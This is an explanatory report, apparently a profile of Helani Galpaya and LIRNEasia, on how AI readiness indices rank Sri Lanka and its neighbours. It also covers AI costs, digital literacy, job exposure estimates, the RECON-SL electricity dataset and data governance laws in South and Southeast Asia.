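# Helani Galpaya and LIRNEasia on AI readiness in South and Southeast Asia

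## Who Helani Galpaya is and how AI readiness is measured

Helani Galpaya researches digital policy and is the chief executive of LIRNEasia, a think tank in Colombo that studies digital and other infrastructure policy across the emerging economies of Asia and the Pacific. Much of her and her colleagues' recent work concerns AI readiness, meaning how far a country has the people, infrastructure, data, institutions and rules it needs to use and govern AI. Several organisations rank countries on AI readiness or related questions, and their rankings often disagree. Sri Lanka, for example, comes second in South Asia on one measure and second from last among 83 countries on another.

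### Galpaya and LIRNEasia

Galpaya studied computer science at Mount Holyoke College and technology policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She worked in banking and management consulting in the United States before joining Sri Lanka's ICT Agency, where she helped carry out e-Sri Lanka, a World Bank initiative. According to LIRNEasia's profile page *Helani Galpaya*, her research subjects include access to digital technology, human rights online, changes in work and skills, and the governance of platforms, data and algorithms.

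Her roles in AI policy have mostly been advisory. She sat on the innovation and commercialisation working group of the Global Partnership on AI, an international body of governments and experts. An older OECD speaker profile, *Helani Galpaya*, also lists a working group on AI capacity building at the UN Broadband Commission. She is on the advisory board of the Indian research centre that produces the CHIPS index, which LIRNEasia is now applying to Sri Lanka. That tie is relevant when assessing LIRNEasia's work with the index.

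Rohan Samarajiva, LIRNEasia's founding chair, ran the organisation for its first eight years, from 2004, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Rohan Samarajiva*. LIRNEasia describes itself as "pro-poor, pro-market". Its *What we do* explains that it favours decentralised innovation, including through competitive markets, and that everything it does must benefit the poor. It also blames existing laws and regulations for holding back digital access in many developing countries. For AI, this outlook implies a preference for cheap access and many small developers over large state projects, with success judged by how much poor people gain.

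### Readiness, adoption, exposure and responsible AI

Readiness is easy to confuse with adoption, exposure and responsible AI. Adoption is how many people or firms use AI now. Exposure is an estimate of how much of a job's work current AI could do or assist, not a forecast of job loss. The World Bank ranks Sri Lanka and Bhutan highest in South Asia on exposure because their workers are relatively skilled. Responsible AI is about conduct, above all whether the people who build and use AI respect human rights.

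AI adoption can grow without improving a country's readiness. An office worker in Colombo can use a foreign chatbot every day in a country that has no AI laboratory, little computing power and no rules on automated decisions. Good infrastructure doesn't guarantee responsible use either, since a government may use excellent data centres to watch its critics.

### How the main indices work

The consultancy Oxford Insights publishes the best-known measure of readiness, the Government AI Readiness Index. For the 2025 edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) scored 195 countries on 69 indicators grouped into six pillars. Earlier editions measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services. The new one measures, more broadly, how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public.

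The six pillars build on one another. A government with policy capacity has a clear AI policy, commits resources to it and cooperates with other countries. It uses that capacity to set rules (governance) and to secure computing power and data (AI infrastructure). Public bodies can then use AI (public sector adoption), and companies and researchers can develop and spread it (development and diffusion). The last pillar, resilience, is the ability to manage the social, economic, environmental and security problems that wide use of AI brings.

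Sri Lanka is 80th in the corrected 2025 results, which Oxford Insights published in January 2026 to replace the incorrect scores it had released in December. *The Road to AI* (2025), an article in the magazine Echelon, gives the country's 2024 rank as 85th of 188. The difference should not be read as a rise of five places, because Oxford Insights changed the question, the indicators and the number of countries between the two editions. The pillar scores, out of 100, are more useful than the rank.

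| Pillar | Sri Lanka (80th) | Bangladesh (75th) | India (27th) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | 72.50 | 69.00 | 96.00 |
| Governance | 56.63 | 63.93 | 64.03 |
| AI infrastructure | 44.09 | 39.02 | 63.31 |
| Public sector adoption | 43.99 | 82.78 | 79.07 |
| Development and diffusion | 33.31 | 26.97 | 54.85 |
| Resilience | 39.09 | 29.64 | 59.46 |

A country's overall rank doesn't show where it is strong or weak. Sri Lanka ranks 80th, below Bangladesh, even though it scores higher on four of the six pillars. This is mainly because Bangladesh scores almost 39 points higher on public sector adoption. Sri Lanka scores best on policy and worst on the strength of its AI sector and the skills to spread the technology.

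The Global Index on Responsible AI, run by a South African think tank called the Global Center on AI Governance, measures how far countries protect human rights as AI spreads. For the first edition, researchers in 138 countries gathered evidence on 19 themes for the two years to November 2023. They recorded government frameworks such as laws and strategies, government actions, and the work of non-state actors such as universities. The Center then adjusted the results with World Bank and Freedom House data on matters like the rule of law and freedom of expression, because a law may have little effect where courts are weak.

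LIRNEasia was one of two Asian hubs for that edition. According to LIRNEasia's *The Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024), its staff supervised the researchers in 15 countries and used a set of guidelines to approve or reject their questionnaires. LIRNEasia later drew on the data it had helped produce.

LIRNEasia then published a regional study, *Responsible AI in Asia* (2025), by Merl Chandana and Sukitha Bandaranayake. Ana Florido co-wrote its second part, and Anushka Jain and Aarushi Gupta of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian organisation, wrote the case study on India. Chandana and Bandaranayake first set out where Asia stands in the index, then present national case studies of good practice and gaps in governance, and finally discuss the developments likely to shape AI governance in the region. The index data end in November 2023, so the regional comparison is now three years old.

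The Center released a second edition on 8 July 2026, according to Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people*. The edition covers 135 countries from November 2023 to September 2025, with one local expert in each country. The main change in method is that it distinguishes more sharply between having a framework and implementing it. A commitment counts as implementation only if it is backed by something concrete, such as a budget, an oversight body or a monitoring system.

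The average score on that stricter test is about 35 out of 100, with 55 for the Global North and 27 for the Global South, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. The researchers found evidence of implementation for 55% of active frameworks worldwide and 45% of those in the Global South. About 78% of the Global South's frameworks are non-binding. Only 18% of countries require governments to disclose the algorithmic systems they use, the weakest result on any indicator.

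Asia's top five are Japan, the Kyrgyz Republic, South Korea, Singapore and China, with no South Asian country among them. The Kyrgyz Republic scores 51.64 and Singapore 45.21, but in the Oxford Insights ranking Singapore is 7th in the world and the Kyrgyz Republic 119th. Both indexes could be right because they measure different things. A country can write protections into its rules before it has much AI to govern, while one with excellent infrastructure may rely on voluntary guidance.

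### The CHIPS framework

CHIPS stands for Connect, Harness, Innovate, Protect and Sustain. The Indian Council for Research on International Economic Relations (ICRIER), a think tank in New Delhi, developed it to measure the whole digital economy and added AI throughout the latest edition. *State of India’s Digital Economy, 2026* (Mishra, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compares 71 countries on 58 indicators, 15 of them about AI.

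The calculation is simple enough to follow by hand. Each indicator goes onto a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

The scale is reversed for indicators where a high value is bad, such as cyberattacks. Connect, Harness and Innovate each count for a quarter of the total, while Protect and Sustain each count for an eighth because the data on them are weaker. Mishra and colleagues calculate the score twice. The "Scale" version uses national totals, such as the number of internet users, and the "Intensity" version uses shares, such as the percentage of the population online. The final score is the average of the two.

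Sri Lanka scores 26.6 on Connect, 7.9 on Harness, 1.7 on Innovate and 40.8 on Protect and Sustain together. These four scores are weighted equally, giving a total of 19.2, which puts Sri Lanka joint 68th with Iraq. More than half of the total comes from Protect and Sustain, but a high score there doesn't necessarily reflect strong defences. A country with little digital activity has fewer systems to attack, so it may score well on ransomware victims for that reason alone. Ethiopia, for example, ranks fourth in the world on these two pillars.

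Much of the disagreement among indices comes from whether they use totals or shares. India is 71st of 174 in the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, which relies mostly on per-person measures, but in the top ten of Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Index, which gives weight to size. Mishra and colleagues defend counting both because large populations bring more users, data and talent. This is a fair argument about which countries will lead in AI, but a weaker one for a small country that wants to know whether its own people and firms can use the technology well. In their data, population accounts for about half of the variation in Scale scores, and Sri Lanka cannot use policy to match India's population. Mishra and colleagues also acknowledge that they built the framework to suit India's circumstances.

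Galpaya was on the panel at the report's launch in June 2026, where she spoke about its implications for countries with fewer resources than India.

### The Asia AI4D Observatory

Existing indices leave gaps for the poorer countries of the region. LIRNEasia now leads a project meant to fill some of them, the Asia AI4D (artificial intelligence for development) Observatory, which began in February 2026. LIRNEasia's partners are the East-West Management Institute, JustJobs Network and EngageMedia. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office support the project, with a budget of CAD 2,998,300 over 36 months, according to IDRC's *Asia AI4D Observatory*. The same Canadian and British programme helped pay for the second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI.

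The Observatory's researchers are to map six "enablers" of AI in South and Southeast Asia: data, compute (the processing power that AI needs), algorithms, skills and labour, the climate for innovation and investment, and policy and regulation. The list overlaps heavily with the Oxford Insights pillars, but it usefully separates data, compute and algorithms, which are often in short supply in different places for different reasons. A country may hold rich public records that nobody can use because they are on paper, while its researchers rent compute abroad fairly easily.

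The Observatory defines responsible AI as safe, rights-based, sustainable, inclusive and suited to its context. This definition covers more than human rights. A crop-disease app that respects privacy but fails on the cheap phones farmers own would not meet it.

LIRNEasia (2026) sets out a three-year plan. The first year is for mapping the enablers, comparing existing AI indices, setting up a community of practice and developing ways to evaluate AI projects. The second and third years are for work with governments, training, developer events and at least one large regional meeting. The team will keep the country comparisons and a collection of responsible AI use cases up to date throughout. In July 2026 the mapping and benchmarking studies were still preliminary, so the Observatory can only be judged as a measure of readiness by its design so far.

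### Sri Lanka in the rankings

Three further results for Sri Lanka seem at first to conflict. In 2024 Tortoise Media, a British publisher, ranked the country 82nd of 83 in its Global AI Index, above only Ethiopia. Samarawickrama's *Sri Lanka sees slow growth in AI use* reports an estimate by Microsoft's AI Economy Institute that 6.6% of Sri Lankans were using generative AI at the end of 2025, against a world average of 16%. But Ada Derana's *Sri Lanka leads South Asia in AI job growth* (2025) describes a World Bank comparison that placed Sri Lanka second in South Asia for ChatGPT users per capita, behind the Maldives.

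The Tortoise result is the easiest to reconcile with the others. Tortoise measures a country's capacity for AI through investment, innovation and implementation, with components for talent, infrastructure and government strategy. People can use ChatGPT on a phone without any of these in their own country, because OpenAI supplies the model and the computing power from abroad. A country can therefore rank near the bottom in producing AI while doing respectably in using it.

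Microsoft's estimate and the World Bank's ranking both concern AI use, and on this they agree less closely. Sri Lanka can rank second in the region and still have a share of users far below the world average, because few people in the region use AI. But Microsoft puts India at 15.7% and Bangladesh at 7.1%, both ahead of Sri Lanka, while the World Bank ranks both behind it.

The World Bank counted ChatGPT users, while Microsoft estimated the use of generative AI tools in general, and their figures are from different dates. These differences could easily reverse the order of Sri Lanka and Bangladesh, which are half a percentage point apart in Microsoft's figures. The gap between India and Sri Lanka is harder to explain this way, because India's share is more than twice Sri Lanka's. Both results can be correct if Indians rely on tools other than ChatGPT much more than Sri Lankans do. That is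 plausible, but neither comparison establishes it, so Sri Lanka's place within South Asia remains uncertain.

Global estimates depend just as much on definitions. The Global Center on AI Governance estimates that 53% of people have used generative AI, more than three times Microsoft's figure. Much of the gap probably comes from counting everyone who has ever tried a tool rather than only those who use one now. Counts of chatbot users also leave out the AI in a bank's fraud checks or a hospital's software, and Chandana has argued that such uses are already common in Sri Lanka.

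Composite rankings can also make small differences in score look large. In the CHIPS ranking, less than two points out of 100 separate Egypt, 60th with 21.0, from Sri Lanka, joint 68th with 19.2. The indices share some data. Six of the 15 AI indicators in CHIPS come from Tortoise and two from Oxford Insights, so Sri Lanka's poor results in CHIPS and Tortoise partly reflect the same indicators.

Sri Lanka does better when its AI preparedness is judged against its economic complexity. Pierre Mandon, a World Bank economist, used the variety and sophistication of each country's exports and research to predict its score in the IMF's 2023 preparedness index. In the World Bank's *AI readiness is a policy choice*, Sri Lanka is one of seven low- and lower-middle-income countries that clearly exceed their predicted scores, along with Ghana, India, Morocco, Rwanda, Tunisia and Viet Nam. Mandon credits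 such results mainly to regulation and ethics, followed by skills. However, countries with simple exports have low predicted scores, which are easier to exceed, and Mishra and colleagues object that the IMF index contains little that is specific to AI, with no indicator for computing power or model development. The comparison still suggests that Sri Lanka's general foundations are better than its 82nd place in Tortoise's index implies.

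LIRNEasia is assessing Sri Lanka against the CHIPS framework at the request of GovTech Sri Lanka, the state's digital agency, and the Ministry of Digital Economy. The assessment includes a legal review and interviews with people who know the sector, neither of which counts towards the international ranking. Gayani Hurulle and Sachini Ranasinghe of LIRNEasia presented the preliminary findings on 17 July 2026 at an expert meeting funded by the Asian Development Bank, according to LIRNEasia's *Expert Consultation on the CHIPS Digital Economy Assessment for Sri Lanka* (2026). Experts from government, industry and universities attended to check the findings and point out gaps, and LIRNEasia is to work their comments into a final report for the government.

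## Whether people can afford AI, use it and work with it

National rankings don't show differences between people in the same country. Galpaya spoke about these differences in August 2026 at a symposium in the Maldives for the public auditors of small island states. She warned of a new AI divide, a gap in the ability to use and benefit from AI, similar to the earlier digital divide. In Sri Lanka, a lack of skills and equipment now seems to be a bigger obstacle than the price of a basic chatbot, but the price of the most capable tools still matters.

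### What AI costs

According to LIRNEasia's (2026) summary of Galpaya's argument, mobile data is cheap in many South Asian countries, but the poorest people still pay more than the international benchmark of 2% of monthly income. Averages can hide this, because a data plan that costs 1% of the average income costs 4% of income for someone who earns a quarter of the average. People who subscribe to an AI service pay about USD 20 a month on top of that, and AI companies don't adjust the price for purchasing power.

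A USD 20 monthly subscription is 2% of an income of USD 1,000 a month. The 2% benchmark is for internet data, so it only gives a sense of scale here. Sri Lanka's gross national income per head was USD 4,670 in 2025, according to Policy Circle's *Upper-middle-income status outruns Sri Lanka’s household recovery*. That is about USD 389 a month, and the subscription would take 5.1% of it.

Households have less to spend than this figure, because national income also includes money that companies and the government keep. The Department of Census and Statistics estimates that the average household had an income of Rs. 120,266 a month in early 2025, or roughly USD 400 for the whole household. One subscription would also take about 5% of that. The official poverty line was USD 54 per person per month in January 2026, according to IPRCC's *Sri Lanka's national poverty line rises to 54 USD in January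 2026*, so a person living on that amount would have to spend 37% of it on a subscription.

A cheaper option is ChatGPT Go, which OpenAI launched in India in August 2025 for 399 rupees (USD 4.57) a month (Ada Derana, *OpenAI rolls out cheapest ChatGPT plan at US$4.6 in India*, 2025). It then offered a free year to Indians who signed up from 4 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users*, 2025). OpenAI also introduced the plan in other countries, including Sri Lanka, Bangladesh, Nepal, Bhutan and the Maldives (Gulf News, *ChatGPT Go launches in Philippines, Pakistan & 14 more countries*).

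ChatGPT Go costs USD 8 a month in the United States and less in some other markets, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026). The only Sri Lankan price available comes from a personal blog post, Thiwanka's *ChatGPT Go Is Now in Sri Lanka*, which put it at USD 5 a month when the plan arrived. That would be 1.3% of Sri Lanka's average national income per head, below the 2% benchmark. The American price would be 2.1%, just above it.

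Many people don't need to pay for AI. According to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?*, free users have unlimited everyday text chats and can talk to ChatGPT by voice. In *Social science undergraduates' perceptions of generative Artificial Intelligence tools*, Silva, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) surveyed arts students at the University of Colombo, with a sample of 341 and a response rate of 57%. Of those who replied, 94% used the free version of ChatGPT and 84% used AI tools every day, mostly on smartphones. Students who use AI may have been more likely to answer, but the survey still shows that regular use is possible without a subscription.

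Galpaya's point about price applies better to demanding work. OpenAI's Go plan doesn't include GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's stronger models. When OpenAI set out its plans in January 2026, the USD 20 Plus plan was the cheapest to offer its more advanced models and its coding agent, Codex. A freelance programmer in Colombo who needs such tools must pay for them from a Sri Lankan income, often while competing for the same contracts as programmers in richer countries. Price therefore creates a divide in the quality of AI people can use, even where basic access is free.

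Free versions haven't made AI use common in Sri Lanka either, judging by the low Microsoft estimate that Samarawickrama reports, so most people must have reasons other than its price for not using it.

Galpaya also thinks AI could narrow the divide. Well-designed applications may help people who have trouble reading, because they can ask a question aloud and hear the answer. Many earlier digital services required users to read menus and fill in forms. Users of voice applications still need a phone and a data connection, and the system must understand their language well.

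She adds that governments can influence who uses online services by how they price them. If the right incentives move most people online, the government saves money on each transaction and can spend the savings on the more expensive service for the few who can't use the digital version.

### Phones, computers and digital literacy

Internet access in Sri Lanka has grown quickly. LIRNEasia's *AfterAccess findings from Sri Lanka released in Colombo today (Event Report)* (2019) reported that 63% of people aged 15 to 65 said they had never used the internet. Galpaya presented those results to the minister responsible for digital infrastructure. A later national survey by LIRNEasia, with a sample of 2,500, found that 44% of people aged 15 and over used the internet in 2021. Rural, older, less educated and poorer people were less likely to use it.

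That survey is now five years old. In more recent official statistics, 63.9% of people aged 5 to 69 used the internet in the first half of 2026, up from 60.4% a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Computer literacy in Sri Lanka lower than 40 pct* (2026). Because these statistics cover that age range and count anyone who has been online at least once in the past year, they aren't directly comparable with LIRNEasia's.

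The government counts people as computer literate if they can use a computer without help, and as digitally literate if they can use a computer, tablet or smartphone without help. Both are low standards, since a five-year-old who can play a computer game counts as computer literate. In the first half of 2025, the computer literacy rate was 38.4% and the digital literacy rate was 70.8%. The breakdown below comes from the Department of Census and Statistics' *Computer Literacy Statistics 2025*, based on a survey of 12,500 households.

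| Group | Computer literacy (%) | Digital literacy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All, aged 5–69 | 38.4 | 70.8 |
| Urban | 52.1 | 79.3 |
| Rural | 36.6 | 69.7 |
| Estate (plantations) | 18.6 | 55.6 |
| Aged 20–24 | 74.6 | 94.5 |
| Aged 60–69 | 8.4 | 29.0 |

A year later computer literacy was almost unchanged at 38.1%, while digital literacy had risen to 72.5%. *Who is using digital devices for what?*, a column in the Sri Lankan newspaper Daily FT, argues that the computer question is out of date because most poorer people go online by phone. The columnist made the same objection in 2017 and expected the computer literacy rate to fall at the next survey from its 2016 level of 27.5%. It has since risen by about ten points, but the columnist is right about phones. Only 21.4% of households had a desktop or laptop in 2025, and smartphones made up about 80% of the devices people used to go online.

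Digital literacy is a better guide than computer literacy to who can talk to a chatbot, and by that measure more than 90% of people in their early twenties can start. But Daily FT's *Digital divide persists despite rising literacy* (2026) notes that formal jobs, education and public administration typically require computer skills. Someone without them can get advice from an AI on a phone, but will struggle to use it on a spreadsheet or a long report. Neither the digital nor the computer literacy measure covers the ability to judge whether an AI's answer is correct.

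### How AI exposure is calculated

Researchers usually estimate AI's possible effect on work by scoring how well AI could do or assist with the tasks in each occupation, or how far its abilities overlap with the skills those tasks require. They combine these scores into one score for the occupation, then use a labour force survey to count the people in occupations that score above some cut-off.

The World Bank's *South Asia Development Update* (2025) takes its exposure scores from an index by Felten, Raj and Seamans, which measures the overlap between the skills an occupation needs and what generative AI can do. An occupation counts as exposed if it scores in the top half of all occupations. The World Bank then adds a second score, complementarity, for how likely humans are to remain essential. Doctors, teachers and call centre agents all have high exposure, but AI is more likely to replace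 call centre agents because their complementarity is low. It may make doctors and teachers more productive because their complementarity is high.

With this cut-off, "exposed" means more exposed than the typical occupation, so the national figure mostly reflects how many people work in offices rather than on farms or building sites. It wouldn't rise if AI became better at every job by the same amount.

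Galpaya raised two objections to such estimates at a panel in New Delhi in January 2026 (LIRNEasia, 2026). One is that exposure doesn't automatically lead to job loss, because AI may take over only some of a job's tasks. The other is that the method assumes that a job in Asia involves the same tasks as a job with the same title in America or other OECD countries. She considers the resulting predictions very questionable.

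An invented example shows how much the second objection could matter. Suppose researchers score four clerical tasks from 0 to 1 and weight each score by the task's share of the working day. One clerk works in an American office with digital records, and another with the same job title works in a Sri Lankan district office that still relies on paper.

| Task | AI score | American clerk's time | Sri Lankan clerk's time |
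|---|---|---|---|
| Entering data | 0.9 | 40% | 10% |
| Drafting letters | 0.8 | 40% | 20% |
| Serving people at a counter | 0.3 | 20% | 40% |
| Finding and carrying paper files | 0.1 | 0% | 30% |
| **Job's exposure score** | | **0.74** | **0.40** |

With a cut-off of 0.5, only the American clerk counts as exposed. Applying the American score to both would wrongly count the Sri Lankan clerk as exposed too. If 200,000 people in a workforce of eight million had this job, the mistake would add 2.5 percentage points to the country's estimated exposure. The American score could also be too low for some jobs. An accountant in a small Colombo firm, for example, may spend the day on routine bookkeeping that an American accountant leaves to others.

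*Measuring AI exposure in the labour market* (Ekanayake, 2026) reports on a session where Hurulle described a further problem with the research, which is that studies define AI differently. Before 2022, they tended to define it broadly, including abilities such as pattern recognition and decision-making. Since the release of ChatGPT, most have concentrated on generative AI, and some now distinguish between generations of language models. Two studies may therefore disagree about the same job because they are assessing different technologies.

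The data also differ in their level of detail. Influential studies often use O*NET, an American government database with occupational codes of up to eight digits. Most low- and middle-income countries have only the four-digit codes of the International Standard Classification of Occupations. Hurulle's example was orthopaedic surgeons, who have their own category in O*NET but share one with many other specialists in the international system. Researchers who convert scores from O*NET to the international system have to average across jobs that may be quite different.

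At the same session, Ali Abboud of the American University of Beirut described an alternative. Abboud's team is building an index for South West Asia and North Africa from expert judgement and job advertisements. Advertisements show what local employers ask for, which addresses part of Galpaya's objection, but they leave out jobs people find through relatives or informal contacts. Abboud also questioned the sharp distinction between helping workers and replacing them. A tool that only assists workers can still reduce hiring, because an employer may need fewer people for the same output if each one can do more.

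### Results for South Asia and Sri Lanka

The World Bank classes about 22% of South Asian jobs as exposed to AI. Around 15% of the region's jobs combine high exposure with high complementarity. Another 7% are exposed but have low complementarity, which puts them at greater risk of replacement. The average share of jobs in this higher-risk group is 15% in other emerging and developing economies. South Asia's share is lower mainly because so many people there do farm work and other manual jobs. Huang (2025), in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, also finds that exposure varies with a country's income level.

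Exposed jobs are a small share of the region's jobs but account for 42% of its wages. About 60% of formal workers are in exposed occupations, compared with only 17% of informal workers, who make up nine-tenths of the workforce. Once the World Bank allows for complementarity, exposure is highest among workers aged 21 to 25. Sri Lanka has high exposure and the region's lowest share of exposed jobs with high complementarity, so complementarity protects its office workers less than it protects India's.

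The effects on women are less clear. Hurulle has said that AI will probably affect women and young people disproportionately worldwide (Ameresekere, 2026, *LIRNEasia Senior Research Manager Gayani Hurulle at CATALYZE 2026*). But the World Bank finds that men are more exposed to AI than women in South Asia. Fewer women than men there have paid work, and those who do are more often in agriculture and other low-productivity jobs. Women's lower exposure therefore partly results from their exclusion from office work.

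In *Occupational exposure to GenAI in SL*, Arunatilake and Vithanage (2025), of the Institute of Policy Studies in Colombo, applied scores from the International Labour Organization (ILO) to Sri Lanka's 2023 labour force survey. They estimate that 1.83 million people, or 22.8% of workers, have jobs with some exposure to generative AI, compared with about 25% globally. The World Bank used different methods to reach its figure of 22% for South Asia, so the similarity between the two results is a coincidence.

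Most of the 1.83 million are at the lower levels of exposure. Just over 187,000 are at the highest level, and 179,290 of these are clerks or clerical support workers. Another 142,000 are one level below. Nearly all agricultural and craft workers have no exposure.

Arunatilake and Vithanage then estimated how many exposed workers could use AI now. Only 480,543, or 26.3%, were digitally literate and had a workplace with digital facilities, which is about 6% of all Sri Lankan workers. The researchers warn that their measures of readiness are imprecise and that better ones could lower the figure. The shortfall is greatest at the lower levels of exposure, where AI is more likely to help workers than to replace them. Clerks mostly have the skills already, and in the official 2025 survey, 96% of those who knew what a computer was could use one. Lack of skills therefore keeps many workers from benefiting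 from AI but does little to protect those most at risk of being replaced.

### How far the estimates survive Galpaya's objection

Her objection applies to the Sri Lankan study. The ILO first assigned its scores to workers in Poland, and Arunatilake and Vithanage call their own results "merely indicative". The World Bank also acknowledges that its task data come from advanced economies and may not fit developing ones exactly. Neither study is precise enough to compare figures as close as Sri Lanka's 22.8% and the global 25%, because a different mix of tasks in one large occupation could remove the gap. Even so, Sri Lanka's labour minister cited the 22.8% figure at the ILO's conference in June 2026, according to Daily FT's *Sri Lanka pushes AI-driven labour transformation at ILO Conference*.

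The broad pattern is much more reliable, because no realistic change in tasks would make a rice farmer more exposed to AI than a payroll clerk. The finding that many exposed workers lack skills or equipment is also fairly reliable because it comes from Sri Lankan survey data, although the borrowed scores determine which workers count as exposed.

Job advertisements separately suggest that AI exposure scores from advanced economies have some relevance to South Asia, because the scores helped predict which jobs lost listings. The World Bank examined 28 million online listings in the region from 2020 to 2025 and compared more exposed jobs with less exposed ones before and after ChatGPT's release. Monthly listings fell by about 20% for the most exposed jobs with the least complementarity with AI, but didn't fall for exposed jobs with high complementarity. The World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting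 job markets in South Asia?* reports that demand for call centre agents fell 24% relative to machine operators.

The listings are mainly for white-collar jobs in Indian cities, where Galpaya's objection is weakest because software developers there probably do similar work to their American counterparts. They provide little evidence about the work of a clerk in a Sri Lankan district office. They also measure hiring rather than employment, and a general slowdown in the technology industry could explain part of the fall.

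LIRNEasia is extending its research beyond exposure scores. It leads a regional network on the future of work, which supports 12 projects on technology, climate change and ageing populations. *Digital Transformation, AI, and Platform Work* (Sudusinghe 2026) describes a meeting that LIRNEasia held with the ILO in Bangkok in June 2026. Participants emphasised whether firms adopt AI and how workplaces adapt. Large firms tend to adopt it first, while the small businesses that employ much of Asia's workforce lack money, infrastructure and expertise. Sudusinghe concludes that widening inequality may be a greater risk than mass job loss. That fits the Sri Lankan figures, in which most exposed workers aren't yet equipped to use AI.

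### Who earns from AI

Workers can use AI productively while most of the profit goes elsewhere. At the New Delhi panel, Galpaya argued that most of the economic value from AI is likely to go to the large multinationals that control the core technology, data infrastructure and platforms. People in India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka have helped build AI systems by labelling data, for example by marking the objects in a picture so that a model can learn to recognise them. Much of this is low-paid gig work, and automation is already changing it or making it obsolete. Software engineers and model developers are better placed in global supply chains, but Galpaya expects that AI may gradually replace some of their work too.

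The World Bank's data support part of this argument. Listings for software developers, among other jobs, fell after ChatGPT's release, and India's technology and business services industry employed 5.4 million people in 2023. But some of the value stays in the region. Jobs that require AI skills pay nearly 30% more than other white-collar jobs, and employers sought such skills in 7.3% of Sri Lanka's white-collar listings in 2025, the highest share in South Asia, as Ada Derana reported. The higher pay goes to a small group with scarce skills, and few of them are the people losing data-labelling work.

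Local firms and consumers also benefit when AI saves them time, and a free chatbot may be worth a lot to a student. The World Bank's wage data and job listings can't be used to compare the size of these benefits with the multinationals' profits, so Galpaya's claim about who gets most of the value is plausible but unproven. She calls for stronger international coordination to share the gains more fairly, because AI development crosses national borders.

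## Whether governments have the data and the capacity to govern AI

A government that wants local firms to build AI, or wants to use AI in its own services, needs data about its country. It also needs laws that let people use the data within limits, and enough staff, money and authority to enforce those limits. LIRNEasia's research suggests that enforcement is Sri Lanka's main weakness. The country has many laws and draft policies on data but has put few of them fully into practice.

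### What it took to produce one Sri Lankan dataset

In 2025, LIRNEasia released RECON-SL, a public dataset on household electricity use in Sri Lanka. Ariyaratne (2026) writes in *RECON-SL* that no such dataset was widely available for the country before. The dataset combines electricity records for 4,063 homes with up to three rounds of interviews about the people, rooms and appliances in each. Researchers can use it to train models that forecast demand, or to study who would gain or lose from a change in electricity prices.

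*Residential Electricity Consumption Dataset for Sri Lanka (RECON-SL)* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026) describes the partners LIRNEasia needed to make the dataset. Lanka Electricity Company (LECO), which supplies about 500,000 homes along the western coast, provided meter readings and customers' contact details under a formal agreement. The Lacuna Fund paid for the work through its awards for climate datasets, and a private company, Survey Research Lanka, carried out the interviews. Sri Lanka has no ethics review boards for researchers outside universities, so LIRNEasia obtained approval through a research group at the University of Moratuwa.

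The work was still slow and the data incomplete. LECO raised concerns soon after the interviews began, and fieldwork stopped from the end of January 2024 until July. Interviewers completed a first interview with about 41% of the households on their lists. Failures in LECO's systems then lost the readings from 350 of the 1,788 homes with smart meters. The other smart meters should have produced about 109 million readings at 15-minute intervals, but the dataset contains only 22 million, or 20%. The monthly billing records are much more complete. The dataset covers only LECO's customers, so it can't represent the whole country.

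Interviewers asked for verbal consent and told participants that LIRNEasia would link their answers to their electricity records. Participants could withdraw at any time. LIRNEasia removed names and addresses, replaced household identifiers with codes and gave locations only by administrative division.

Algama and colleagues contradict themselves about whether someone could identify a home by combining the dataset with other data. They warn of this in the main text but call it impossible in an appendix. The warning is more convincing, because the survey covers a home's age, floor area and solar panels and its residents' ages and occupations, and a neighbour could recognise an unusual combination. The team had not carried out a comprehensive data protection assessment. Anyone may copy and reuse the data, so if a participant withdraws, LIRNEasia can correct its own version but can't recall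 copies that others have downloaded.

LECO's meters were already recording electricity use, and most of the effort went into making the readings available and useful. A similar dataset on health or farming would need new negotiations with whoever holds the records, unless the government set a standard procedure for sharing them. Sri Lanka drafted a national data sharing policy in 2013 but has never adopted it, according to LIRNEasia's report on the country, *Data Governance Framework* (Natesan and Rajapakse, 2025).

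### Laws that widen access to data and laws that narrow it

That report is part of a study of data governance, meaning the laws, policies and practices that determine who may collect, see, share and use data. The study covers India, Indonesia, Nepal, Pakistan, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Thailand, with a separate report on data protection in South Korea. LIRNEasia's regional report, *Harnessing Data for Democratic Development in South and Southeast Asia* (2025), examines how privacy, open data, security and AI policies conflict. It also examines policies that don't suit local conditions or that governments lack the capacity to carry out.

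For Sri Lanka, Natesan and Rajapakse analysed laws and policies and interviewed officials. They did most of the research in late 2023 and early 2024 and updated some of it later. The study's researchers asked the same questions about each country, including how its government resolves conflicts between laws. They also asked whether governments had responded to weak capacity by simplifying the law or tolerating incomplete implementation.

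The researchers sort laws by their effect on access for citizens, consumers and companies. Right to information laws, open data policies and open technical standards widen access, while privacy, security and copyright laws narrow it. Powers that let a government see citizens' private data don't count as widening access. Natesan and Rajapakse stress that narrowing access isn't necessarily bad, because privacy and public security require it.

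This method reveals conflicts that a study of privacy law alone could miss. An official's salary, for example, is personal data under one law and information the public may request under another. The two kinds of law overlap, since a data protection law can let people see their own records while restricting everyone else's access.

Pranesh Prakash, who co-led the study, summarised its findings in slides for an event in Colombo. The table sets out the main judgements in Prakash (2025).

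| Area | Better examples | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Right to information | Sri Lanka, India | India's law and practice have become weaker |
| Open government data | Indonesia, India | Pakistan and Nepal have no government-run portal |
| Open technical standards | India, Indonesia, Philippines | No country does a great job |
| Rules that keep data inside the country | Nepal's are more limited | India, Thailand and the Philippines have the most harmful ones |
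| Data protection | None | No country balances it well with research, free speech and innovation |
| Open policymaking | Some individual departments | No country does really well overall |

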